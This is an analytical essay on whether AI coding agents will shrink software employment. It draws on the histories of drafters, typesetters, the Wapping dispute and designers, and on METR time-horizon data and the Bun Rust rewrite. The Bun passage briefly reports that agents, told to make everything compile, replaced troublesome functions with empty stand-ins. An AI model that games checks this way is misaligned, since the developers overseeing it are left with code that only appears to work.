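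A shortage of experienced engineers caused by reduced junior hiring would take years to appear. On the Bureau's figures, about 4.6 percent of developers and testers leave the occupation each year, and a 22-year-old whom nobody hired in 2024 would have become an experienced engineer around 2030. Rising pay for beginners would be an early sign of scarcity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT appeared, but the difference has since narrowed. It may also have come from firms hiring fewer of their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise average pay even if no individual's pay increased.

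## Who gains: workers, employers, customers or tool makers?

When a firm saves on salaries by hiring fewer junior engineers, the money could go to the engineers who stay, the firm's owners, its customers, or the company that sells the AI tool. Job counts can't show who gets it, and average pay shows only part of the answer. Drafters' pay at most kept up with prices while their numbers fell, so most of what CAD saved must have gone to other people.

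### What happens to one saved hour

The median software developer in the United States earns about $65 an hour, assuming a working year of 2,080 hours. If an AI tool saves that developer an hour on a customer's order, the saving produces money to divide only once the firm pays for one hour less or sells something the developer makes in the spare hour. A developer who takes a longer break instead also benefits, but that benefit won't appear in records of pay, profit or prices.

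Once the firm has turned the saved hour into $65, how that money is divided depends on who has alternatives. The amounts in the table are invented and assume that the tool normally costs $5 for each hour it saves.

| Situation | Developer | Firm | Customer | Tool maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this firm has the tool | $0 | $60 | $0 | $5 |
| Its rivals have the tool too | $0 | $0 | $60 | $5 |
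| Rivals have it, but few people can do the remaining work | $40 | $0 | $20 | $5 |
| Rivals have it, but only one company sells it | $0 | $0 | $10 | $55 |

A firm that gets the tool before its rivals can charge the old price and keep the savings. Once the rivals buy it too, any of them can quote $60 less and still earn what it did before, so the savings go to the customer. Workers' pay rises if the remaining work needs a skill that few people have, because firms compete for those people. If only one company sells a tool that works, it can charge nearly the full $65 that the tool saves, because firms are still slightly better off buying it.

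A union can win workers a share of the savings from automation even if their skill is not scarce, as long as they can stop production together. But if customers have already received all the savings, the firm has none left to share, and a raise would push its price above its rivals'. Unions therefore do best where employers face little competition, or where the union has members at all the competing firms.

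Customers can also gain without paying less. Cash machines cut the number of tellers needed to run an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, according to Bessen (2015). Banks used the savings to compete for customers by opening 43 percent more urban branches, so part of the gain went to customers as shorter trips to the bank, which a price index would not measure.

### Printers: a share of the savings, then jobs for life

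In printing, strong unions helped workers get a larger share of the industry's income. Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich (1984), in *Accounting for Labor's Share*, studied this labor share in American printing and publishing from 1946 to 1978. It was higher where more of the workforce belonged to unions, and in some of their estimates frequent strikes also raised it. Large firms and heavy use of machinery lowered it. The unions' effect was strongest before 1962.

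Pay can rise even as the labor share falls. Suppose a printing firm buys new machines, and its income rises from $1 million to $1.5 million while its wage bill rises from $600,000 to $750,000. With the same number of workers, average pay rises by a quarter, but the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent. The owners have to pay for the machines out of their half. So the study is better evidence that unions affected how income was split than that machines made printers poorer. Thirty-three years is also a short period for separating causes that were all changing at once.

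In New York City, Local 6 of the typographers' union could in effect veto new machines at the daily papers, and even the foremen belonged to it. Freeman's *Working-Class New York* describes how the local struck four papers in December 1962, partly over typesetting from punched tape, and the owners of the other four locked out their staff. The strike lasted 114 days. The settlement raised wages, shortened the working week slightly, limited the use of tape, banned layoffs because of it, and gave the printers a share of any savings from it.

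A union's demand for a share of the savings could also stop a paper from automating. In the mid-1960s the New York Post tried to install a computer to speed up typesetting, and the union demanded half of the savings in wages. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper was in financial trouble and gave up the computer, as Time's *Unions* reported. Even a financially healthy paper might have done the same. Suppose a computer saves $100 a week in wages and costs $60 a week to run. If the printers take half of the wage savings, they get $50 and the paper loses $10. Both would gain if they instead split the $40 left after paying for the computer.

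By the 1970s the papers needed the printers less. According to the media history website History of Information, the local's president, Bertram Powers, disguised himself as an apprentice in September 1973 to get into a printing trade show. He asked a salesman whether the latest photocomposing machine was worthwhile, and the salesman told him it was worthwhile enough to make unionized printers irrelevant. The following spring the Daily News printed two million copies a day without its printers.

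That July, the union still won lifetime jobs for the printers already at the Times and the Daily News. In return, the papers could automate as much as they liked for eleven years. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number of printers covered at 1,785, of whom 810 were at the Times. The papers could shrink the workforce only as people left, so they offered $2,500 to anyone who retired and gave each printer a six-month paid leave. Members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press* (1974).

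History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* is a 1981 interview with Helen Zalph, a Daily News printer. By then the composing room had half as many printers as when the new system started, and they were doing "almost double the work or more." If the halving dates from the 1974 contract, about 9 percent of the printers left each year. To estimate roughly what the guarantee was worth, suppose the machines made half the printers unnecessary on the first day. Without the guarantee, the papers would have saved half the payroll every year. With it, they kept paying the surplus printers until enough had left, which took about seven years and used up nearly half of the savings for that period. After that, the papers kept all the savings.

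Lifetime job guarantees were still valuable around the end of the 1990s. According to CWA, the communications union that the typographers had joined, Detroit's newspapers offered about 90 workers with these guarantees a lump sum of $70,000 each to retire early. Even after inflation, that was several times the New York bonus of 1974.

The printers were bargaining over more than money. Zalph missed the old print shop, where a non-printer who touched the metal type "was chased right off the floor." Now reporters had their own terminals, and the union couldn't tell if one of them quietly corrected a story, which was supposed to be printers' work. The contract protected the printers' wages, but the machines had already removed their ability to stop the paper.

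The union contract did nothing for people who would have become printers later. They had no vote on it, and it gave the papers the right to eliminate the jobs they would have held. The firms that Raymond and Dillon studied did something similar without a union contract, keeping the developers they had and hiring fewer juniors. In both cases the loss fell on newcomers, who were the least able to bargain.

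### Wapping

In London the printers got much less. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* describes how the print unions at News International, Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company, chose who filled every vacancy outside journalism, set the number of people on each shift and decided who could do which task. Owners had put up with this partly because high labor costs discouraged anyone from starting a rival paper. The Independent later put the wages of the best-paid printers at the equivalent of £100,000 a year. In effect, owners and printers shared money from readers and advertisers who had few other papers to choose from.

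Murdoch equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, and secretly recruited people to run it while he was still negotiating with the unions. The unions went on strike on January 24, 1986. The next day the company dismissed the strikers, because its lawyers had advised that under a 1982 law it could avoid redundancy pay by dismissing all of them. About 5,500 people lost their jobs. The unions picketed for a year and twice rejected Murdoch's offers of compensation, and a court seized the larger union's funds for organizing unlawful boycotts. The unions gave up in February 1987, and most other national newspapers soon stopped recognizing them.

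Murdoch's Australian company negotiated similar changes with its printers' union over the same period. The union kept its recognition at the new plants and won large voluntary severance payments. Blissett, a former union official, interviewed News International managers, who said the company would have made concessions if the London printers had walked out in the fall of 1985. Wapping wasn't ready then, and Murdoch was short of money after buying Twentieth Century Fox. Blissett thinks the new technology and heavy job losses would have come anyway. If that is right, bargaining power had little effect on how many printers kept their jobs but a large effect on the severance the others received.

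Petley reports in *The Revolution That Wasn't* that News International's wage bill fell by £45 million a year, while its profits rose from £39.1 million in 1985 to £165 million in 1988. The wage saving accounts for only about a third of that rise. Petley, a media scholar hostile to Murdoch, also credits two windfalls that established newspaper groups enjoyed in the 1980s: the sale of shares in the news agency Reuters and the sharp rise in value of their old Fleet Street offices.

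Readers of *The Sun* and *The Times* gained from lower prices, but only seven years after the printers lost their jobs. In 1993 Murdoch cut the price of *The Sun*, and that September he cut *The Times* from 45 pence to 30, and later to 20 on weekdays. The first nine months of the price war cost him about £45 million, the same as a year's savings on wages. The cuts were part of an attempt to take readers from the *Telegraph*, and Petley calls them predatory pricing. The *Independent* couldn't match them, and its daily circulation fell from 329,000 to 302,000 in two months. The British competition regulator took no action and considered the price war healthy for consumers.

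Many people expected cheap typesetting to bring new newspapers, whose competition would have passed the savings on to customers sooner. Several started, but nearly all failed, some within weeks. Typesetting had become cheaper, but new printing plants had not, and the *Telegraph*'s cost about £75 million. Publishers also spent £25.3 million on television advertising in the first three months of 1987, much more than a newcomer could afford. *The Independent*, itself one of the newcomers, later took a kinder view, crediting Wapping with almost two decades of prosperity that kept more national titles alive. Petley and *The Independent* may both be right, since higher profits can keep an old title going and also pay for driving out a new one.

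In software, new phone apps face the same obstacle. Cheaper code doubled the number of new apps, but the number of people downloading them barely rose. When one cost of entering a market falls, the other costs still protect incumbents.

### Designers: the top tenth and the rest

When workers gain from automation, the gains may go to only some of them. Typesetters' work passed to graphic designers, but Bessen reports that the median designer's wage was stagnant for 30 years. Over that time, the pay gap between the median designer and the best-paid tenth widened, and that top tenth now earn six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers.

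His explanation is that the tools kept changing. Designers worked mostly for print until the web arrived, and then smartphones required another set of skills. Schools went on teaching print design. Employers hesitated to pay for training, because a trained designer could leave and the training would soon be out of date. Designers hesitated to invest in it too, because a technique learned on one firm's software might be useless at the next. The most talented taught themselves and built reputations that employers could check. Everyone else continued to work mainly in print, and the higher pay went to the few with the scarce skills.

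The economist Gary Burtless, whom Bessen quotes, argues that there is no skill shortage because employers who can't find workers should be raising pay, and median pay has not risen. Bessen replies that the median worker doesn't have the skill in question, so a shortage would instead widen the pay gap between the top and the middle. That gap did grow among designers, but unusual talent or fame at the top could also widen it, so the pay figures alone don't prove Bessen right.

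Bessen's 2016 study looked at many occupations and found that pay was more unequal within those where more people used computers. He estimates that this relationship accounts for 45 percent of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the best-paid tenth of the whole American workforce and the median worker, and for 38 percent of the growth in the gap between the median and the lowest-paid tenth. These are statistical associations, and an occupation whose members differ a lot in ability might simply have more use for computers.

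Drafters are an exception to the pattern, since the range of their pay didn't widen between 2006 and 2025. Bessen's reasoning suggests this is because nearly every drafter used CAD by 2006 and technical colleges taught it, so drafters could take the skill to another employer and no small group had it to themselves. Something similar happened more slowly to nineteenth-century weavers, whose factory wages stagnated for decades, then rose sharply once skills and training became standard.

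Supervising AI agents looks more like web design in 1998 than CAD in 2006, because the tools change every few months and few people have had time to become known for using them well. Bessen's account therefore implies that developers' pay will spread out, with a few people earning a great deal and median pay hardly changing. In May 2025 the best-paid tenth of developers earned at least 2.6 times as much as the lowest-paid tenth, compared with 2.2 times for drafters. If Bessen is right, the ratio for developers should grow over the next several years. But it could shrink if firms stopped hiring the juniors at the bottom of the range, which would be an unwelcome change.

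### What the makers of CAD earn

Autodesk, which released AutoCAD in 1982, had revenue of $7.21 billion in the year to January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Autodesk* (2026). It forecast revenue of $8.10 billion to $8.17 billion for the following year and an operating margin of 26 to 28 percent, which would give an operating profit of a little over $2 billion.

The 180,200 drafters in the United States earn about $12.3 billion a year, using median pay as the average. The 145,800 drafting jobs that disappeared between 1990 and 2025 would cost employers another $9.9 billion a year at today's pay. That is more than Autodesk's worldwide revenue, which includes sales to engineers, architects and builders who never employed a drafter. Autodesk has done very well, but it can't have captured all of the saving on American drafters and probably took a small part of it. A full account would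 also include the revenue of other companies that sell CAD software.

Competition explains some of this. In the 1980s buyers moved from minicomputer CAD systems to much cheaper desktop ones, and minicomputer vendors could not hold their prices once a tolerable substitute existed. An established vendor's protection now is more likely to come from its customers' habits and archives. A firm with thousands of drawings in one program's format, and staff who know that program, will pay a good deal to avoid switching.

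Job and pay records can't settle whether engineering firms or their clients gained. That would take design fees for comparable buildings or machines from before and after CAD. The answer also depends on how firms charge. If an architect's fee is a percentage of the construction cost, faster drawing doesn't reduce the client's bill, and the firm keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower percentage. If the firm bills by the hour, the client gains at once. Engineers may also have gained, since they took over drafters' work and earn about 45 percent more than drafters. But that gap is for a single year, and it could have been just as large in 1980. Only if the gap had widened would it suggest that CAD raised engineers' pay.

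### Who is gaining from AI code so far

Some of the time that AI saves doesn't turn into money. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet even people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains earned no more than similar workers who didn't. Most Danish workers in these occupations negotiate their pay with their employer every year, so they had a chance to ask for a raise.

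*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated the average saving at 3 percent of working time and found that little of it passed through to wages. For an American developer on median pay, 3 percent is worth about $4,100 a year. Unless the tool also improves the work, a firm that spends more than that on AI for each developer pays the tool maker more than it saves. Heavy users of coding agents presumably save far more than 3 percent, but they also have larger bills.

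The framework of one saved hour makes the Danish result less surprising. A developer can't demand more money for using a tool that every other developer can also use. Pay should rise for people who can do something the tool makes scarce, such as reviewing what agents produce. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for Danish workers who used chatbots and changed occupation than for other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. People who change occupation may also be more ambitious than those who stay.

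*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that after ChatGPT appeared, earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to AI and unemployment in them did not change. It compared whole occupations, while the Danish study compared users with non-users in the same line of work and so would miss any effect if AI raised everyone's pay in an occupation. But the rise in earnings may only reflect a fall in the hiring of low-paid beginners, which also shows up in the payroll data on young workers.

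The tool makers' share depends on the price of AI, which is falling so fast that no company can charge much for long for what last year's best model could do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall.

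Tool makers can still collect more in total, because customers use more AI as it gets cheaper. A firm that gives its agents 20 times as much work at a thirteenth of the price pays about 50 percent more than before. Customers also tend to want the newest model, which has fewer substitutes.

In Amodei's illustration, the AI company charges a fifth of what people charge, which leaves four-fifths of the value to employers and customers. At Epoch's rate of decline, the company would find it difficult to keep even that fifth if several companies sold comparable models. It would be easier if firms became locked in to one provider, as Schieferdecker expects. Amodei expects tool makers to profit from the model's ability, while Schieferdecker expects them to profit from the cost of switching.

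Customers of software companies are the least likely to gain automatically. A vendor writes a program once and sells it thousands of times, so the price of a subscription has little to do with the hours of coding behind it. Cheaper code lowers the price only if new competitors appear or if customers can credibly threaten to do without the vendor. That threat is credible from the companies that told McKinsey they had skipped a software purchase because they could build the tool themselves. A company that shows its vendor a rough working version of its own expenses tool when the contract comes up for renewal may get a discount without ever finishing the tool.

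## Does AI differ too much from CAD for the comparison to hold?

CAD left people to decide both what to build and how to draw it, while a coding agent can turn a description into a tested program. Agents are also improving and spreading faster than CAD did. AI may therefore affect software jobs more than CAD affected drafting jobs, at least in work that a computer can check.

### How much of the job agents can do

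METR, whose early trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually completes twenty-minute tasks and usually fails at day-long ones.

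The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year later it was about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

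The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a tenfold increase doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

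Real work is harder for agents than these tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as cleaner than paid work and notes that agents do worse on messy ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. That is close to the 50 percent success rate METR uses, but on tasks about a ninth as long as METR's 27 hours. Naam's (2026) figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. He considers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

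An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if checking is cheap. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the developer needs *c* hours to find out whether it has succeeded. If the developer does the task by hand after a failure, the expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

If a task takes a developer 20 hours by hand and an AI agent succeeds at it half the time, redoing the failures by hand adds an average of 10 hours. With three hours of checking, the average total is 13 hours, a saving of seven. With 12 hours of checking, it is 22, which is worse than not using the agent. When a computer does the checking, checking takes the developer almost no time, and the agent can try again until it succeeds.

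### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows what agents can do when checking their work takes little effort. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and many of its bugs were memory-management mistakes that the Rust language catches before a program runs. Bun's creator estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need a year to rewrite it by hand. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with about 64 copies of Claude working at once (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). If his estimate is right, he did about 65 times as much per working day as an engineer without agents. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 40 percent of a year's pay for three developers at the national median.

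Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one. He tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. When the agents kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, the agents had replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins when told to make everything compile.

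Sumner could work this way because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a different language from the program itself, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. In two days the agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has reason to show Claude at its best. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the project "extremely sophisticated", which suggests that few people could have directed it as well.

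The nearest equivalent in a drawing office would be redrawing an existing building in a new notation. The old program settled what the new one had to do, so Sumner had much less to design than someone starting from a customer's request. The rewrite also took no work from the three hypothetical engineers. Sumner says the team would never have stopped for a year to do it by hand and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. Work that would otherwise not have been done is the kind of extra demand Bessen's forecast relies on.

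### Work that a computer can't check

Agents do much worse on tasks where a person has to judge the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. When the three had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

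OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor inside the company. By September, OpenAI believed it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The description of the intern's work would also fit a junior developer's first year or a drafter's whole career.

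Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding, rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can score them. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a product or the structure of a system that has to last ten years. This is a problem for Amodei's argument that AI companies will train each new model on whatever the last one did badly.

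Amodei is right that agents do far more of the job than CAD did, so Congdon's example of drafters understates the risk to developers who mostly write well-specified code. For developers who decide what to build and are responsible for the result, the evidence so far favors Schieferdecker's view. That would change if AI companies found a good way to train models on work without automatic checks.

### Partial and complete automation

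Bessen models the time needed for one unit of work as the sum of the times needed for its tasks, so the distinction he draws between partial and complete automation matters here. Suppose a developer spends six hours writing and testing the code for a feature, and four hours deciding what the feature should do and checking it with users. If an agent takes over the six hours, the developer finishes features 2.5 times as fast. If it also takes over three of the other four, the developer is ten times as fast. As long as some of the work still needs a developer, enough extra demand could in principle keep every developer employed, but once none of it does, no amount of demand would.

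Machines have very rarely taken over all of an occupation's work. Among the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one that automation had eliminated, elevator operators. Others disappeared for different reasons. Boardinghouse keepers ran out of boarders, and people stopped using the telegraph. Predictions of complete automation also have a poor record. In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, fully automatable with the technology of the day. Three years later Bessen found that none of them had been fully automated.

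Typesetting doesn't contradict Bessen's count, though it looks like a counterexample, because desktop publishing automated only part of the work and shifted the rest to designers and office workers. Bessen distinguishes automation from this kind of shift, such as when travelers use an airline's kiosk to do the ticket agent's job.

Bessen's count is much less reassuring than it seems. It covers only occupations that ended because machines did all of their work, but workers also need to know how often an occupation collapses when machines do most of the work and somebody else does the rest. A forecaster who told typesetters in 1990 that machines almost never automate a whole occupation would have been right, but most of the typesetters would still have lost their jobs.

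Of all software workers, computer programmers may be the most like elevator operators, but Bessen would probably class them with the typesetters, because a developer or a manager has to tell the agent what to make.

Bessen's low count makes Amodei's forecast look unlikely only if AI resembles the machines of 1950 to 2010. In 2016 he allowed that AI might one day automate whole jobs, though he expected this in few occupations in the near future. The typesetters' history supports Congdon's position most, since it shows that an occupation can collapse while automation is still partial.

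### How fast the tools spread

| Tool | On sale | How far it had spread |
|---|---|---|
| CAD on desktop computers | December 1982 | One CAD workstation for every nine drafters at the end of 1983; most drafters used CAD about 20 years later |
| Desktop publishing | Mid-1980s | No visible effect on the number of typesetters in 1990; 34,280 desktop publishers in 2002 |
| Copilot for businesses | January 2023 | Each month, about 4 percent of large GitHub customers without it bought it |

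At 4 percent a month, half of those companies would have bought Copilot within 17 months. The rows measure different things, and many developers may ignore a tool their company has bought. But the gap between 17 months and 20 years is too wide for these differences to explain fully.

Computers in general spread slowly too. In 1997, according to Bessen, 77 percent of American workers were in occupations where between 10 and 90 percent of people used a computer at work. CAD needed expensive new machines, and drawing offices were full of paper drawings that somebody had to redraw or keep using. Developers already had computers, and their code was already in files that an AI model could read.

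Speed matters because some people leave every occupation each year, including about 4.6 percent of developers and testers. If half the jobs disappeared over 20 years, employment would fall by 3.4 percent a year, which employers could manage by not replacing everyone who left. Over five years, the same loss would be 13 percent a year, and employers would have to dismiss people. Drafting mostly declined at about the slower pace. Losing the same number of jobs would do much more harm at the speed Amodei expects.

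Retraining also becomes riskier when the tool keeps changing. A drafter could take a two-year college course in CAD and expect to recognize the software at the end. At the current rate METR reports, the time horizon would double between six and seven times in two years, roughly a hundredfold increase. A student choosing a course now has to guess whether the trend will last that long.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable the tools are. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years. They don't think such bottlenecks are permanent, and they want institutions to work on removing them. The contract reviews that delayed Copilot at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied were a small bottleneck of this kind. Cost is another bottleneck. Some AI researchers run up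 bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen, which is about what a company pays 44 developers a day on median salaries.

AI companies have changed quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September, OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. But AI companies have the best access to the tools and the strongest reason to use them, so they are a poor guide to how fast a bank or a hospital will change.

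The reply is more convincing about reorganizing work than about hiring. A company may need ten years to redesign how it builds software, but it can stop recruiting juniors almost immediately. The firms that adopted Copilot cut junior hiring within about a year, long before most of them could have reorganized much else. Slow reorganization therefore gives developers who already have jobs time to move into design and checking, as Schieferdecker expects, but it does little for people trying to enter the occupation.

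### Choosing cases after the fact

Drafters and typesetters come to mind as precedents largely because their numbers fell, so their histories can't show how often automation shrinks an occupation. If tools like CAD had reached 100 occupations and 20 had shrunk, anyone who looked at only two of those 20 would find that automation shrank every occupation they studied.

One can just as easily choose examples in which jobs grew after automation. Barcode scanners cut the time cashiers spent checking out goods by 18 or 19 percent, yet the number of cashiers has grown since scanners were widely adopted in the 1980s. Software for searching legal documents took over work that paralegals used to do, and the number of paralegals also grew robustly. Bessen gives both examples, and he could have chosen them because they suit his argument.

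His study of 317 occupations is a better answer, because it covers those that grew and those that shrank. But he dropped 24 others that didn't appear in the data for every year, and occupations wiped out by automation would be among the most likely to go missing. Those 24 held less than 3 percent of the workers in any year, so they could hardly change the average, but they could matter a good deal in estimating how often occupations collapse. Autor and Thompson's sample has a similar gap, since they had to leave out typists and bank tellers.

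The cases can show how the jobs disappeared. Engineers began to draw for themselves, designers began to set their own type, and employers didn't rehire after a slump. Each of these is worth looking for in software, whatever share of automated occupations shrinks. Bessen has better evidence on that share, and Congdon's one well-chosen trade can't outweigh it.

What a precedent seems to show depends as much on when a forecaster looks at it as on which occupation they choose. In 1990, a forecaster would have found 326,000 drafters, 24,000 more than in 1982, and slightly more typesetters than in 1980. Both trades would have seemed to prove that jobs could survive computers. Bessen reports a record number of software developers in February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, but the number of drafters was still above its 1982 level more than seven years after AutoCAD's release.
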